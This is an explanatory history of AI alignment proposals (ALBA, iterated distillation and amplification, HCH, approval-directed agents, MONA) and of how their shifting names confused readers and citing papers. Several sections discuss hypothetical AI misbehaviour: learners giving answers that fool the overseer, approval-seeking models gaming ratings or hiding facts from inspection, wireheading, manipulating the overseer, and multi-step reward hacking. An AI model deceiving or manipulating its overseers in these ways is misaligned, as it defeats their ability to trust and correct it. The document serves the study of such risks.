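The program begins with an untrained A. This puzzled one reader, who thought it should begin by distilling H. Another reader explained that the two are equivalent, because H can ignore assistants that output nonsense, so Amplify(H, A) is just H in the first round.

### ALBA and IDA side by side

The loop is recognizably ALBA's, but several parts that ALBA had fixed are loose in Cotra's version:

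| | ALBA (2016) | IDA (March 2018) | What Cotra left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts the loop | Hugh, working alone, scores the answers of a weak agent, A1 | H trains A[0] with a narrow technique, such as imitation | Which technique |
| What amplifies | Hugh works with many copies of the fast agent | H works with many copies of A[t] and aids such as external memory | How H should divide the work, which Christiano's code for ALBA had specified |
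| What distils | The fast agent learns to get high scores from the slow one | A[t+1] learns by "narrow, robust techniques" to reproduce the amplified system's results | **Whether the learner seeks rewards or imitates** |
| What restrains the learner | A limit that keeps its capacity below its overseer's | The narrowness of the training | How capable the learner may become |
| What must survive each round | Being "aligned at capacity c" | Alignment with H's values, with no "misaligned optimization" | What "aligned" means |

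Cotra called IDA a template with slots for the distillation and amplification procedures, and acknowledged that these procedures rely on capabilities nobody has yet.

The choice in the distillation row matters most because it changes how the scheme is likely to fail. Errors could accumulate if the learner imitates, or it could learn to give answers that fool the overseer if it seeks rewards. Cotra's wording leans towards imitation, since A[1] should "reproduce" results and she hopes that training will add no new behaviours, but her list of narrow techniques also includes learning from rewards.

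A reader of the post thought the two versions differed completely in safety. If A[0] is a rock, and each amplified system is one human with two copies of the current learner, then A[1] imitates one human, A[2] imitates three, A[3] imitates seven, and A[n] imitates 2ⁿ − 1. The reader considered this version safe, because imitation is safe, and the version with rewards unsafe, and asked whether people could agree on separate names for them. Another reader had noticed that the word "overseer" also had two meanings, since the overseer is a passive template in imitation learning and oversees something only in the version with rewards.

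The same gap affected Yudkowsky's critique. In its first sentence, on MIRI's website, he wrote that Christiano had described the approach in "ALBA" and "Iterated Distillation and Amplification", as if the two posts set out one proposal. He thought the attraction of the approach was that exact imitation of people avoids the dangers of reinforcement learning. Christiano replied that he didn't find perfect imitation plausible and wasn't relying on it. Yudkowsky could easily have got his reading from Cotra's post, but hardly from the ALBA post, where the learner doesn't imitate anyone.

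The meaning of "aligned" is loose partly because Cotra's post came out about a month before Christiano published his definition. She writes about preserving alignment with H's values. Under another of Christiano's posts that spring, a reader told a critic that in some versions of IDA, A[1] can't learn H's values. The reader explained that A[1] is supposed to learn corrigibility, and that much later a more capable agent uses its ability to learn the values of whoever it serves, who may not be H. Someone who knew the scheme only from Cotra's summary would expect the first round to pass on much more than corrigibility.

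Her assumption that A[0] is nearly human-level also departs from ALBA, in which A1 is weaker than Hugh so that he can catch its mistakes. According to a later comment under the post, Christiano said in a discussion that he would probably correct this passage. The commenter found it unchanged on Medium and in the November 2018 repost.

Cotra lists three conditions that seem necessary for success. The first two, that distillation preserves alignment and that amplification preserves alignment, are close to ALBA's two lemmas. The third is that there is a threshold of general capability above which a person, given enough time, memory and similarly intelligent assistants, could eventually solve any problem that an arbitrarily intelligent system could solve, and that some human experts are above it. Christiano had raised this as a question with the relativity textbook, and Cotra states it as an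 assumption. She notes that Ought, a non-profit, was gathering evidence on the second and third conditions.

She expected a finished IDA agent to need about as much computation to run as any other learned model, but left open how much training would need. A year earlier, Christiano's target had been 20 per cent extra computation. One sceptical reader of the AlphaGo Zero post tried to estimate the delay, and gave a 5 per cent chance that building an aligned IDA agent of general ability would take at most twice as long as building an unrestricted one, and a 30 per cent chance that it would take at most ten times as long. To make these estimates, the reader had to define IDA narrowly, with distillation done by supervised learning that had been made safe. The reader remarked that a broad definition might include asking alignment researchers to sit in a room with a whiteboard and think of new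 approaches.

### The name without the D

Christiano was already using a shorter name in March 2018, when he described his approach in *Prize for probable problems* as "centered on iterated amplification". Commenters called the approach "IDA". The post offered $10,000 for the best evidence that the approach was doomed. The largest award, $5,000, went to Wei Dai for a post and discussion about how hard it is to learn corrigibility in small pieces.

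In March 2017 Christiano had offered his loop only as a way to align model-free reinforcement learning. In the prize post, he also wanted aligned versions of systems that plan ahead with a model of the game, such as AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero.

The shorter name reached a wider public on 22 October 2018, in OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification*, a post by Christiano and his colleague Dario Amodei. They presented the technique as a way to produce a training signal for tasks too large for a person to perform or judge. They assumed that a person can identify the smaller parts of a given piece of a task and can do very small pieces unaided. For example, someone who can't secure a whole computer network can still divide the job into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers and combinations of the two, and can say whether one line in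 a log file looks suspicious. The post doesn't use the word "distillation", but it includes the step, in which AI systems learn to solve each larger task directly once people have solved examples by breaking them up.

### The training loop in the 2018 paper

The technical version appeared the same month. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, call the human expert H and the learner X, and write Amplify^H(X) for H working with several copies of X. They also train a second model, H′, to imitate H, because people's time is expensive. Four processes run at once:

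1. H answers a question Q with X's help. H asks a subquestion, X answers it, and after a fixed number of subquestions, k, H gives a final answer A. The system records every step.
2. H′ learns from these records to predict which subquestions H asks and what final answer H gives.
3. H′ takes H's place and answers many more questions with X's help. Each one yields a pair, (Q, A).
4. X learns from the pairs to give A as soon as it sees Q.

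One of the paper's examples is choosing between two designs for a city's public transport. H might ask which design is more useful, which costs less and what could go wrong with each, then weigh the answers. After learning from enough records of H doing this, H′ can ask similar questions and weigh the answers as H would. X learns to give the final answer directly. In later rounds it can also handle harder subquestions, such as how to compare construction costs with maintenance costs decades away.

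Nobody scores answers in this loop. H's standards, including value judgements about which risks are acceptable, enter only through which subquestions H chooses and how H combines the replies. H′ imitates a person, and X imitates H′ working with X. This is very different from the approval-maximization in ALBA's name, but Christiano and colleagues write that X could instead maximize a reward based on the amplified system's judgement, and they suspect that many important applications would need this. The names "iterated amplification" and "IDA" therefore cover both imitation and reward maximization.

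The paper also replaces the sequence of separate agents, such as ALBA's A1, A2 and A3 or Cotra's A[0], A[1] and A[2], with a single X that keeps changing while it helps to produce its own training data. To keep this process stable, the subanswers come from an average of X's recent versions. X "chases this moving target", a phrase Christiano had used a year earlier about A and the Go program's p.

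The target only needs to be slightly better than X. If ten copies of X working together do 10 per cent better than one copy, X can learn from them. Repeating this process many times should lead X to approximate an exponentially large team of copies of H. With three subquestions per question, four levels of delegation correspond to a team of 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 people. This is a finite version of HCH, though the paper doesn't use the name.

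The experiments covered five toy problems and used a hand-written program as H. Using H′ saved much of H's time. The program supplied between 6,000 and 24,000 decisions per problem, whereas ordinary supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers. The paper leaves open whether real people could break up real tasks in this way.

### Predecessors in the paper

Christiano and colleagues name *expert iteration* as the closest earlier method. It trains a network to imitate a slow search that the network itself guides, and AlphaGo Zero is the best-known example. They say the main difference is that expert iteration has an external objective, such as winning the game. They also compare their method with inverse reinforcement learning and with debate, a 2018 proposal in which AI systems argue for opposing answers before a human judge.

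"Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts" doesn't mention distillation, ALBA, approval-directed agents or Cotra's post in its text or references. The reference list has three papers that Christiano co-wrote and none of his essays. It does include a blog post by Amodei and Jack Clark on faulty reward functions, so an aversion to citing blogs doesn't explain the omissions. "Algorithm learning", the first half of ALBA's name, appears in the discussion of related work, but it refers to other people's research, which, unlike the new method, assumes access to correct answers.

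A reader who started from the paper would trace the idea to game-playing programs and have no reason to look for Arthur and Hugh. The Alignment Forum sequence that Christiano began publishing a week after OpenAI's post included the history that the paper left out, under the new name. Its introduction, in *Iterated amplification*, presents his 2017 essay *Benign model-free RL* as an outline of iterated amplification. Cotra's post kept its original title in the sequence.

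## How readers and citing authors coped with the names, 2018–2026

Between July 2018 and November 2020, three readers published long guides to Christiano's approach because people found the existing explanations confusing. Much of the guides' text discusses what his terms mean. Researchers who cite the approach in papers rarely discuss the terms, and most cite the same text.

### Zhu's FAQ

Alex Zhu said he wrote *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018) because he had been confused himself. He had met others with similar trouble and had asked Christiano for clarification many times. Even so, earlier drafts contained serious errors that Christiano asked him to correct.

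The FAQ came out on 1 July 2018, four months after Cotra's summary. Zhu recommended the summary as an introduction but also described a common misconception that a reader could easily take from it. Many people thought the agenda consisted only of running an aligned assistant for longer, training a new assistant to imitate the result, and repeating, much as AlphaGo Zero improves its play.

According to Zhu, imitation mainly gets a new agent started, and most of the assurance that the agent is aligned comes from scoring its work on many tasks and questioning it about its reasoning. He compared the overseer to a tax authority that examines few returns but punishes cheats so harshly that nobody takes the risk. If cheating gains an agent one point and the overseer examines one answer in a thousand, the penalty has to be about 1,000 points to deter cheating. This assumes that the overseer always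 recognizes cheating in the answers it examines.

Zhu also found that people used "HCH" to mean two things. In *weak HCH*, each person in the imaginary tree can only break up a question, pass the pieces down and read the answers. In *strong HCH*, the people can also talk to each other directly and share an external memory. Zhu reported that most people took "HCH" to mean the weak version, while Christiano by then always meant the strong one.

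The difference matters for questions such as whether people who don't know calculus could design a rocket. In weak HCH, each person starts from nothing and has to pass on everything in an answer, while in strong HCH they can build up notes that none of them fully understands. Zhu thought the task looked difficult for weak HCH and possible for strong HCH, though the details still confused him. Two people could therefore disagree about whether "HCH" can design a rocket and both be right about the version they had in mind.

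Yudkowsky didn't want to put much effort into arguing with Zhu's FAQ until he knew how much Christiano agreed with it. The FAQ now includes a note that Christiano has no major disagreements with it and endorses it as a reasonable account of his views. Christiano also made it the appendix to his sequence, *Iterated amplification*.

One forum member later wrote that the FAQ was the first thing that helped them understand the whole agenda rather than bits and pieces of it, and that it was a major reason they eventually worked on the agenda. This is one person's recollection, but it suggests that the essays alone were not enough for a willing researcher to understand the whole agenda.

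### Rice asks how the schemes differ

The list of terms on Rice's wiki page *Iterated amplification* has thirty-eight names in twenty-eight entries. HCH alone has four: "HCH", "Strong HCH", "Weak HCH" and "Humans consulting HCH". The list includes "bootstrapping", which Christiano had dropped by 2016, and "ALBA", without marking either as out of use. It has "aligned" but not "intent alignment". The readings on the EA Forum's *Paul Christiano* page include a list Rice compiled of the 2018 discussions between Christiano and Dai.

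In September 2019 Rice asked on a forum how all the iterative or recursive approaches to alignment differed. The question named eight:

- ALBA
- HCH, weak and strong
- iterated amplification
- debate
- meta-execution
- recursive reward modeling
- factored cognition
- factored evaluation

Rice hoped to find a small set of features that would turn one template into each of the eight, and proposed nine candidates, including who splits up the questions, who gives feedback, and how the learner trains. Rice hadn't looked into ALBA, because of a "vague impression" that iterated amplification had superseded it.

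Rohin Shah answered that only some of the eight were approaches to alignment, meaning something people could one day build that would produce an aligned AI. He skipped ALBA for the same reason as Rice and sorted most of the others by whether anybody could build them and what the system learns. In a *task-based* scheme, the system learns to do a job, such as auditing a company. In a *reward-based* scheme, it learns to judge how well a job was done, so that its scores can train another system.

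| Name | Could anyone build it? | Task-based or reward-based |
|---|---|---|
| Weak HCH | No, it is an ideal | Task |
| Strong HCH | No, it is an ideal | Task |
| Factored cognition | Yes, with people and no machine learning | Task |
| Factored evaluation | Yes, with people and no machine learning | Reward |
| Iterated amplification | Yes, with machine learning | Task |
| Recursive reward modeling | Yes, with machine learning | Reward |

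"Factored cognition" is the hypothesis that strong HCH can solve any task by breaking it into pieces, and "factored evaluation" is the same hypothesis about scoring. Shah treated meta-execution as a component of other schemes and said that debate wasn't really recursive.

Rice said Shah's answer was helpful, but asked why he had put IDA under "task", since Rice had understood that its learner could train on either kind of signal. Shah said he had meant the version that learns by imitation, which he called the canonical example and the one that explanatory articles describe. But when Christiano commented on a draft explanation of IDA, he wrote that he preferred to do distillation by maximizing the overseer's approval. So by 2019 the standard example of IDA was not the version Christiano preferred, and Rice and Shah had set aside ALBA, the scheme whose name included "approval-maximization",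 when comparing the schemes.

Rice and Shah also had to work out whether HCH was a chain or a tree. Shah had first described weak HCH as a chain, in which each person consults one copy, who consults one more. A chain can calculate 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, because each person can multiply one number by the answer from the next. Rice asked how a chain would decide whether someone should have laser eye surgery, a question that splits into several, such as what the operation costs and what can go wrong. Rice also noticed that Zhu had described a tree. Shah reread the sources, agreed with Zhu and corrected his answer.

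Shah, who had written a newsletter summarizing alignment research, was one of the best-informed readers of this work. If he could misremember the structure of HCH, a newcomer was unlikely to work it out from the name.

Another participant in the thread asked what to read about meta-execution. Someone replied that it might no longer be relevant, since nobody seemed to have discussed it much recently. Three years earlier, meta-execution had been Christiano's preferred way to amplify an agent. The list didn't show which names were out of date, so readers had to ask.

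### What the D stands for

Chi Nguyen (2020), in *My Understanding of Paul Christiano’s Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda*, wrote that people who didn't work directly on IDA were often confused about it. Nguyen had spent about four weeks on it in the summer of 2019, as a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, and had no background in machine learning or AI safety. Nguyen published the guide a year later without updating it.

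Nguyen thought that no existing explanation was both complete and easy to understand. Christiano's sequence could be quite difficult. Cotra's post and a video by Robert Miles were easy but limited. Zhu's FAQ clarified important points without setting them in context, and a long podcast interview explained some of Christiano's intuitions but wasn't comprehensive.

Christiano reviewed the first third to a half of Nguyen's account of the agenda, and Nguyen included his comments beside the text they corrected. Nguyen had described the agenda as a safe version of "self-play" methods, in which a program improves by playing against itself. Christiano replied that it had no particular connection to self-play, and that he wanted to compete with deep learning more broadly. The comparison with AlphaGo Zero, which does play against itself, may have contributed to the mistake.

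Nguyen had also written that IDA was meant to prevent catastrophic mistakes, but Christiano said it was meant to prevent only intentional catastrophic actions. That limit follows from his 2018 definition of alignment, but not from the ordinary meaning of "safe".

When Nguyen reported Christiano's 2018 intuition that corrigibility implies alignment, Christiano replied that he didn't really think so, "though I may well have said it". A careful reader of Christiano's exchange with Dai would have learned a claim that he no longer held.

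Several readers liked having the errors and corrections side by side. One said the misunderstandings were probably common, so seeing them was more useful than reading a text that had been right from the start.

Nguyen began the guide's summary by writing that IDA "stands for Iterated Amplification". A reader asked why the acronym had a D. Nguyen had explained in a footnote that the agenda's real name was "Iterated Amplification", but that people still often called it "Iterated Distillation and Amplification", or "IDA" for short. In reply, Nguyen agreed that the mismatch was confusing and considered switching to the longer name. Another reader suggested introducing the longer name first and then using "Iterated Amplification" for short.

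Nguyen used "IDA" for Christiano's research agenda, and the ordinary words "iterating", "distilling" and "amplifying" for a general way of training AI, which includes AlphaGo Zero. In that general sense, iterated distillation and amplification needn't be safe.

One reader was glad to see "distillation" in the name, which the shorter "iterated amplification" leaves out. This reader had first thought iterated amplification meant that an AI would break every task into pieces whenever somebody used it, which sounded far too slow to compete. Distillation removes that objection because the system breaks tasks up during training and later answers directly.

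*A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate* (2020) appeared three months after Nguyen's guide and was written for people who had found earlier explanations confusing or intimidating. According to its first footnote, the proposal was most often called "Iterated Amplification" and most often abbreviated "IDA", though some people wrote "IA", and all these names referred to the same scheme.

The guide needed a new term, "stock IDA", for the version in which a human amplifies a model by consulting it, because the general scheme leaves open how to do amplification and distillation, and an explanation has to choose some way of doing each. A footnote discusses the choice between reinforcement learning and learning from examples. It ties the choice to whether the system acts by itself or only answers questions, and notes that Christiano's sequence doesn't explicitly address this.

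People still used the longer name in conversation. In an April 2021 episode of Filan's podcast, Beth Barnes, who researched debate, introduced her subject as closely related to "IDA or Iterated Distillation and Amplification, Paul's idea".

How closely debate and iterated amplification are related depends on what the second term covers. Geoffrey Irving, who proposed debate, had called it a variant of IDA. Christiano wrote in a forum discussion that iterated amplification was a very general framework, but that debate didn't obviously fit within it. He also worried that such a broad label might make it harder for other researchers to get credit for ideas that happened to fit.

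### One essay with several dates

Readers who had settled on a name still had to find the right text. LessWrong has two entries for Cotra's essay, with different titles and dates almost nine months apart. In March 2018, habryka posted a link to the essay and asked for permission to copy the whole text. The repost followed in November.

LessWrong's topic page *Iterated amplification* gives the November date for Cotra's essay. It lists Yudkowsky's critique under 19 May 2018 and Zhu's FAQ under 1 July, so the essay appears to have come out months after Yudkowsky criticized it and Zhu recommended it. The date for the critique is also too late, but by less, since Yudkowsky had written it up by 16 March.

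*Approval-directed agents* appeared on LessWrong four years after it was first published. A historian who relied on the LessWrong date would place the essay a month after the paper on amplification and conclude that approval direction was a refinement of amplification, which actually came later.

Search terms don't help much either. Rice's wiki page, LessWrong's topic page and Christiano's sequence are all titled "Iterated amplification", but the term refers to a research agenda on the wiki, an approach on the topic page, and a training scheme with its intuitions and open problems in the sequence.

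An author can avoid the dating problem by citing the original posts, as Hubinger did in his 2020 overview of proposals for safe AI. He dated *Approval-directed agents* to 2014 and gave its address on Christiano's blog. The address contains the words "model-free decisions", which suggests that Christiano once had yet another title for the essay.

### What later papers cite

There doesn't seem to be a systematic study of how researchers cite this work. A small, hand-picked sample of one overview from 2020 and six works from 2025 and 2026 gives some idea, but it can't show how common any citation habit is.

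Most of the recent works mention the method in a survey of *scalable oversight*, the general problem of supervising AI systems that may be more capable than their supervisors. These surveys give each proposal a sentence or less, and their descriptions of the method differ.

*The Oversight Game* (2025) describes the proposal as "bootstrapping alignment", with humans supervising easy subtasks that combine into supervision of harder ones. The summary is fair, though it uses "bootstrapping", a word Christiano had dropped.

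*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes both iterated amplification and recursive reward modeling as ways to break hard evaluation problems into simpler ones. This fits recursive reward modeling, but in the 2018 amplification experiments the system learned to answer questions, and the expert broke up those questions rather than the evaluation of answers. In Shah's terms, the paper describes a task-based method as a reward-based one.

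Iterated distillation and amplification and recursive reward modeling are easy to confuse because they are related. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed learning a reward function from interaction with the user and then training an agent to maximize it. In the recursive version, earlier agents help the user judge later ones. Hubinger treated recursive reward modeling as a form of amplification in which reward modeling replaces the distillation step. Most authors now list the two proposals separately, which hides this connection.

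*Confirmation bias* (2025) cites Christiano and colleagues for the more general claim that a weaker system's feedback could improve a stronger system if the weaker one can judge it accurately. They discussed training on such judgements only as a possible extension of the method they tested.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts "Debate and amplification" under one heading with one reference, but describes only debate, in which two models argue and a human judges which argument is more compelling. A reader would assume that the two words mean the same thing.

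*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) uses the name "Iterative Amplification" and lists it among techniques that researchers have proposed but not yet evaluated on realistic tasks. The group's heading, "Amplified Oversight", also covers debate. The paper thus names the whole field with a form of the word "amplification", which Christiano had used for one step in his loop.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) lists iterated amplification among the proposals that researchers could test by "sandwiching". In a sandwiching experiment, a weaker group of people uses a model to try to match a stronger group.

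In the table, a dash means that the work doesn't bring up the idea where it introduces the method.

| Work | Name for the loop | Cited for the loop | Cited for approval direction | Cited for HCH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | Amplification, in several versions | Christiano and colleagues, 2018 | *Approval-directed agents*, 2014 | *Strong HCH*, 2016 |
| *Confirmation bias* | None | Christiano and colleagues, 2018 | – | – |
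| *Human-AI Complementarity* | Iterative Amplification | Christiano and colleagues, 2018 | – | – |
| *The Oversight Game* | Iterated amplification | Christiano and colleagues, 2018 | – | – |
| *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* | Iterated amplification | Christiano and colleagues, 2018 | – | – |
| *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* | Amplification | One reference, shared with debate | – | – |
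| *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* | Iterated amplification | Christiano and colleagues, 2018 | – | – |

Five of the six recent works cite "Christiano et al., 2018", which evidently means the paper from October of that year. That paper cites none of the essays, so readers can't follow its citations back to them. None of the seven cites the ALBA post or Cotra's essay for the loop, though Zhu, Nguyen and other guide writers recommended Cotra's essay to beginners.

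The names don't fully explain this. Researchers usually prefer to cite papers over blog posts, and this method had one obvious paper. It would probably have received the citations even if Christiano had used a single name since 2014. Citing authors also had little need for the history, because they were listing alternatives to their own work. Hubinger, who was comparing versions of the method in detail, did cite the essays.

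The descriptions are better evidence than the citations that the names caused problems, since three of the six descriptions blur amplification with something else. But some of that blurring also comes from condensing the ideas.

### Were the ideas simply hard?

Much of the evidence supports the view that the approach would have confused people under any name. Zhu listed four major open problems, one of which was to define corrigibility precisely enough to prove anything about it, and a different name would not have solved that problem.

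Some of the arguments are also difficult regardless of the names. To show that a modest reasoner can eventually solve very hard problems, Zhu imagined an exceptionally clever person who knows only arithmetic and takes 2,000 years to prove Fermat's last theorem. He then supposed that a slightly less clever person needs 100 years for each year of the first person's progress, and repeated this step twice more, so that an ordinarily bright person would need 2,000 × 100 × 100 × 100 years, or two billion. Readers can doubt that time makes up for ability so reliably, whether the argument is about HCH, ALBA or IDA.

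The awards in Christiano's *Prize for probable problems* are further evidence of this. Besides Dai's, they included $3,000 for an argument about security amplification. These critics had understood the proposal well enough to find weaknesses in it. The evidence is limited, though, because the contest rewarded reasons to think the approach was doomed, not complaints about wording, and people who were confused probably didn't enter.

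Wei Dai (2019), in *List of resolved confusions about IDA*, found IDA especially confusing even compared with other topics in AI alignment. He attributed some of this to the difficulty of communicating subtle, unfinished ideas, and thought that more specific language or further explanation could fix the rest. He listed the confusions he thought people had mostly resolved, partly for his own use, because he kept losing track of the discussions and falling back into misunderstandings that Christiano had already cleared up.

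The list has eleven entries, and about seven of them mainly concern what a word or phrase means. For example:

- "Alignment", in Christiano's writing, was sometimes short for "intent alignment".
- "Act-based agent" had once meant a simpler AI that tries to act as a person would. Most people now used it for an AI that serves someone's short-term preferences as they would be after long reflection.
- "Preferences" usually meant what someone would want after such reflection, and not what they would say if asked today.

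The last of these can change a conclusion. Suppose a chess player would move her knight if she had to choose at once, but would move her rook after a day of analysis. Most people would call the knight move her short-term preference, but Christiano would say it was the rook move, because he used "short-term" to describe the decision she was making, not how long she had thought about it. An assistant that serves her short-term preferences in this sense may therefore refuse to do what she has just asked. One reader complained that the idealized meaning had taken the short name, leaving the longer "preferences-as-elicited" for the ordinary meaning.

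Other questions remained after the terms were clear. One reader went back and forth on whether IDA should be safe because it starts from imitating humans, because corrigible agents tend to become more corrigible, or because researchers will find ways to prevent rare disasters. The reader thought Yudkowsky had assumed the first reason and Christiano had replied with the last. Another wondered whether distillation meant reinforcement learning alone or a mixture with imitation, because Christiano had recommended the mixture in one essay and Dai had listed only reinforcement learning. This question was partly about the word and partly about the design, which Christiano kept changing.

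Dai's list is one careful reader's selection, and it leaves out unresolved confusions, which are probably the ones that came from the ideas rather than the wording. Still, it shows that wording caused real trouble for someone who had followed the work for years. Most of its entries about wording concern old words that took on new meanings. New names caused milder trouble, such as the missing D, and sometimes prevented confusion. Readers could tell from "strong HCH" that the people in the tree could now share a memory, and from "intent alignment" that the problem was narrower than "alignment" suggested. The confusion returned when Christiano shortened the names to "HCH" and "alignment".

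## Distinctions that disappeared and distinctions that came back, 2018–2026

Readers could tell from the name "ALBA" that the learner seeks approval, and from "approval-directed agent" what an agent aims at, regardless of its training. "IDA" is less specific, so writers could apply it to systems that differ in ways that matter for safety. Four distinctions became harder to see: between copying an overseer and seeking its approval, between an agent's aim and the procedure that trains it, between the three kinds of act-based agent, and between keeping good intentions and gaining ability. Later researchers brought some of these back, usually under new names.

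### Copying the team or seeking its approval

In the February 2016 version of ALBA, the fast agent learned from scores alone. In IDA, distillation could mean either learning from scores or copying. A reader of Cotra's post asked for separate names, and two years later Hubinger supplied them. He writes Amp(M) for a human who answers a question with help from a model, M. In *imitative amplification*, M learns to give the answer Amp(M) would give. In *approval-based amplification*, M learns to give the answer Amp(M) would rate highest.

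Suppose a city asks whether an old bridge can carry trams. There are four possible answers, and the "team" is a person working with copies of M. The numbers are invented:

| Answer | Chance that the team would write it | Team's approval (0 to 1) | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, if the city strengthens two piers | 90% | 0.90 | Yes |
| Yes (a hasty answer that ignores the piers) | 10% | 0.30 | No |
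| A polished but false proof that the piers need no work | 0% | 0.95 | No |
| A cheaper repair that nobody on the team would think of | 0% | 0.93 | Yes |

A model that copies the team gives the first answer nine times in ten and never gives the last two. A model that seeks approval gives the false proof every time. But if the team recognized that the proof was false and rated it 0.1, the same model would propose the cheaper repair, which is better than anything the team would have written. Seeking approval can lead a model to both good and bad ideas that the team would never have had, so the result depends on how well the team can tell them apart.

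Hubinger explains the safety difference by asking what each version would become with perfect training. Imitative amplification becomes HCH, a tree that contains only people. HCH could still go wrong, depending on who the people are and how they behave, but the designers have some control over that. Approval-based amplification becomes a tree in which people alternate with models. The newest model tries to please a person who consults an older model, which tried to please a person who consulted a still older one, and so on. To show that this tree is safe, one has to reason about all of these models, any of which may have found a way to game its rating. Hubinger thinks this would be quite difficult.

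The difference also affects inspection. In Hubinger's versions of both schemes, the team examines M for signs of deception during training. An approval-seeking M has a direct incentive to fool the team, so it might hide facts or become harder to inspect. But it might also learn to give the team more useful information, which would help the team inspect it.

When one name covers both versions, people can take an argument for one as an argument for the other. The claim that all the important thinking comes from people applies, at best, to imitative amplification. Zhu had reported that Christiano relied mostly on scoring the agent's work and questioning it. So anyone who trusted IDA because it copies people trusted it for a reason that Christiano did not depend on.

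Approval-based amplification may well be the more useful version. People often recognise good ideas that they could not have produced, and ratings may teach a model more per example than comparisons with the team's answer. But Hubinger pointed out that if a persuasive but bad idea takes years to fail, the approval-based system will look better than it is until then.

The word "distillation" leaves open the choice between imitation and approval, which can be defended. The boundary between the two is not sharp. In a footnote, Hubinger describes an approval signal in which the person writes down an answer before seeing the model's answer, then rates the model's answer by how close it comes. In the bridge example, the piers answer would then score highest, and both the false proof and the cheaper repair would score badly. A model trained on this signal ends up copying the person. The guarantee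 for imitation is also weaker in practice than in theory, because M reaches HCH only with unlimited data, an infinitely large model and unlimited training time. Some designs also mix the signals, as Christiano's code for ALBA did.

Still, even when training is imperfect, a model trained to imitate the team gains nothing from a persuasive falsehood that the team wouldn't write, while one trained to win the team's approval does. Hubinger's labels distinguish these two kinds of training.

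### The agent's aim and the way to train it

"Approval-based" describes a training signal, and a model trained on approval can end up pursuing something else. Training on approval is therefore not enough to produce an approval-directed agent like Arthur. Hubinger distinguishes *outer alignment*, whether people would like a model that really pursued the training objective, from *inner alignment*, whether training produces a model that does pursue it. He adds that approval-based amplification could produce approval-directed agents if the trainers could verify that the model is *myopic*, meaning that it chooses its output by a fixed standard and not by the output's consequences.

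The name "IDA" hid the distinction between the agent and the procedure for training it, because people came to call Christiano's whole agenda by the procedure's name. Anyone who decided that the procedure wouldn't work could easily dismiss the agent too. Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make AI safe if it works like the human brain, tried to separate approval direction from what he calls its IDA baggage in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (2026). He writes that he has always doubted IDA. He thinks that systems trained that way would be too weak to play an important part in causing or solving the problem of superintelligent AI, but that there might be something to approval direction.

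He argues against IDA partly on the grounds that a learner can't learn by imitation how to keep learning. This objection applies more directly to imitative amplification than to the approval-based version, so his rejection of IDA may be partly a result of the merged name. He also cites earlier arguments by Yudkowsky and others without repeating them.

Byrnes explains the purpose of approval direction using a 2018 discussion of *wireheading* by Abram Demski, another alignment researcher. Wireheading means getting the signal of success without succeeding. A machine that tries to maximize a number in its own memory will edit the number. The remedy is to judge each plan by the machine's present standards. Editing the number achieves nothing by those standards, so the machine rejects that plan.

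Demski called this the easy problem. The hard problem is that a machine trying to maximize a person's evaluation may deceive or manipulate the person to do so. Approval direction applies the same remedy, with the person as the standard. The machine judges a plan to brainwash Hugh by what he thinks of it now, and he thinks it's terrible.

The remedy has two difficulties, and Byrnes doesn't claim to have solved either. A person can't inspect billions or trillions of candidate plans, so the machine needs a learned stand-in for the person, which may be wrong. The stand-in is also limited to what the person knows, so it can't evaluate plans for inventing a technology that uses concepts no human has.

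Christiano meant amplification to deal with both difficulties, because assistants can help a person judge more plans and harder ones. Byrnes rejects that answer and looks for another in human psychology. He imagines Alex, who admires an honest man, also called Hugh, and takes pride in being honest himself. Alex would love Hugh's approval but dislikes the idea of tricking him into giving it, even if he is certain the trick would work. The Hugh he imagines disapproves as soon as Alex thinks of the trick. Byrnes concludes that approval direction is compatible with general intelligence, since something like it occurs in people.

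One commenter asked what would happen if the imagined approval drifted from what is actually good, since nothing would correct it. Byrnes answered that he had no plan for aligning AI, in that post or anywhere else, and was only trying to clarify one piece of the problem. Another reader questioned his dismissal of IDA, and noted that GPT-5.4 Pro, an OpenAI model, had probably solved an open problem from FrontierMath, a collection of hard mathematics problems. That is evidence that current models can do original mathematics, but it is little evidence about Christiano's loop, because the reader didn't show that such a loop had produced the model.

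People used one name for both the agent and the amplification procedure because an approval-directed agent with an unaided overseer knows no more than the overseer does, and Christiano designed the procedure to remove that limit. Byrnes's post partly supports this usage, because the two difficulties he leaves open are the ones that amplification was supposed to solve. But someone can reject amplification and still want to solve those difficulties, and separate names for the agent and the procedure make that position easier to state.

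### Training on approval without the loop

A group at Google DeepMind had already separated approval from amplification in practice. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) presents "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", a method that trains an agent on approval of its single steps and doesn't use amplification.

They wanted to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward through a series of steps that its designers would not want. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent in state s learns to choose the action a that maximizes

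r(s, a) + E[v(s′)],

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the state that follows, and v(s′) is the total reward the agent can expect from then on. The second term is what makes the agent plan ahead. It also gives the agent a reason to prepare a trick now that will pay off later. MONA replaces that term with a judgement by the overseer:

r^I(s, a) + r^A(s, a).

Here r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. For example, an agent that books restaurant tables gets no immediate reward for opening the booking page, but the overseer approves because it is a sensible step. The agent can carry out long plans this way, as long as each step makes sense to the overseer.

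The overseer must make this estimate without seeing how things turn out. Otherwise the later rewards come back in through the approval.

Arthur also took the action with the highest estimated rating, so MONA's rule is close to Christiano's from 2014. The main difference is that Arthur compared the ratings Hugh would give each action, whereas a MONA agent learns from ratings it actually receives. It therefore still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the present step. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent has an incentive to control the current approval but not later states or rewards.

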